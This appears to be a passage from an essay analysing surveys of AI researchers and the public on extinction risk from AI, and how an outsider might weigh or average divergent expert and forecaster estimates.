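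The arguments received a lot of attention but had little visible effect on opinion, perhaps because researchers formed their views without them. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. A general sense that powerful technology is dangerous doesn't depend on open letters, and it could have become stronger in 2024 because the leading models were improving faster.

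The content of the publicity also matters. Hanna, the researcher who studies tumours in medical scans, could have read about every event in the table without coming across instrumental convergence. She would have learned that famous people were worried, which she might have known since 2015. The newcomers at the Harvard event, who raised their estimates by 12 points, had spent an hour hearing reasons. The flat median after the extinction statement is therefore a fair test of whether endorsements persuade researchers, but a very poor test of whether the arguments do.

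The survey answers may be too coarse to show a change in opinion. A researcher who thinks "small chance, don't know" may answer 5% both before and after becoming somewhat more worried. But this would hide only gradual changes, not a large number of researchers becoming convinced, since by 2023 even a small shift was enough to move the median on the general question.

Finally, different people answered each time. AI Impacts drew on more venues from 2023 on, and the response rate fell with each round. The field also grew quickly. Suppose every researcher who answered 5 percent in 2016 had moved to 10 by 2023, but newcomers who answered 2 percent made up more than half the 2023 sample. The median would have fallen to 2 although nobody had become less worried. A change in who answered could also raise the median without anyone changing their mind.

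These interpretations can all be partly true, and nobody has the data to tell how much each one explains. AI Impacts could survey the same people again to see whether their answers had changed. It could also randomly assign respondents to read the one-sentence statement, a page of argument, or nothing before the extinction question. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much, if at all, endorsements or arguments change researchers' opinions.

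Both series also miss relevant people. ESPAI probably includes few employees of frontier companies, and the employees who speak publicly chose to do so. Marks's claim about senior staff and Coxon's about private fears could therefore be true without showing up in either series. An anonymous survey of everyone at one large laboratory, with a published response rate, would be a good check. Nanda's "at least 10 percent" sounded shocking in a video, but half of ESPAI's respondents had anonymously entered 10 percent or more 21 months earlier.

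### What the public thinks

Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults. Public First conducted the poll online from 13 to 15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's post. Seventeen percent described the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "almost certain", 20 percent as significant and 26 percent as moderate. The agency rounds the total of 63 percent up to about two thirds.

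The public seems more likely than researchers to pick an extreme answer. In the 2023 ESPAI, only about one respondent in twenty gave a probability of 70 percent or more. But percentages are hard to compare with phrases, because "moderate" might mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. A person might also be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting that it will.

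Among the public, 48 percent thought AI was good enough and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. In December 2024, researchers were evenly split between wanting a slower and a faster pace. This gap may be due as much to the events of 2026 as to any difference between experts and the public. Most voters for both major candidates saw at least a moderate risk, including 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's. About half of those polled thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

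Because the poll was taken only once, it can't show how much Coxon's resignation changed people's minds. The evidence on researchers is even weaker, because the Cybernews poll of October 2026 was very small and asked different questions from ESPAI's.

### What an outsider should infer

Hanania took up the economist Scott Sumner's question of how someone outside the field should judge the probability of doom. He argues that a non-expert can usually trust a consensus of experts, but he describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1 to 100 percent, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

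An outsider could average the experts' estimates, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 50 percent. The ordinary average is about 25 percent. Forecasters often average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The odds here are about 0.001 and 1, which gives 0.032, or a probability of about 3 percent. The ordinary average makes sense if the outsider thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. The other method makes more sense if both are making rough estimates from the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. So she has to judge why the experts disagree before choosing a method.

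She could instead follow the people with the best forecasting record. The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argues that everyone should move towards the superforecasters' low estimates, because Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that specialists are not very good at prediction and that superforecasters are much better. The post also rejects motivated reasoning as an explanation for the gap between the two groups, because a similar story could explain the opposite result just as easily.

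The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 16 percent, which was 16 times the superforecasters' figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and 2.5 times the domain experts'. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander found it awkward that both groups were so far from his own view and the views of people he trusted. He asked whether forecasters' usual incentives work for an event after which nobody can collect a prize. Superforecasters and experts later proved about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions. That removes the main reason for preferring the superforecasters on this subject, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer the experts.

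The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI experts are the right people to ask about policy. In the Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, he compares them with the public-health experts who had the dominant voice during the Covid-19 pandemic, when he thinks American schools stayed closed far too long. He thinks checks and balances for AI are a task for social and political scientists. This is a good argument against letting engineers decide how much growth or freedom to give up for safety. It is weaker on whether a training method produces systems with the wrong goals, because an economist can't answer that by weighing costs.

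*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, argues from base rates rather than expert concern. It says that a forecaster should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. But anyone who checks the historical record will find no human extinction, because after one nobody would be left to check. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for lifts or aeroplanes. It is still some evidence that long-standing dangers, such as asteroids, pose a low risk, but machines more capable than people have no such record.

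An outsider can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 88 percent of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause, which suggests far more agreement than exists among researchers. More expensive models also gave higher estimates of the risk, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, so the answer an outsider gets may depend on which model she uses.

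A precise number may not be necessary. One reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. That is convincing for measures that cost little. For expensive ones, the difference can determine whether they are worthwhile, since a measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by 0.2 percentage points in one case and 1.7 in the other. The date matters too. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* emphasizes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Someone who expects the danger in the distant future can reasonably favour research now and restrictions later.

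Another reader noticed that a low estimate may already include the effects of regulation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that governments will act, which would leave a 1 percent risk, and a 20 percent chance that they won't, which would leave a 20 percent risk. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

and she would probably type 5, the median answer in 2023. A politician who cited her answer as a reason not to regulate would be choosing the case in which she puts the risk at 20 percent.
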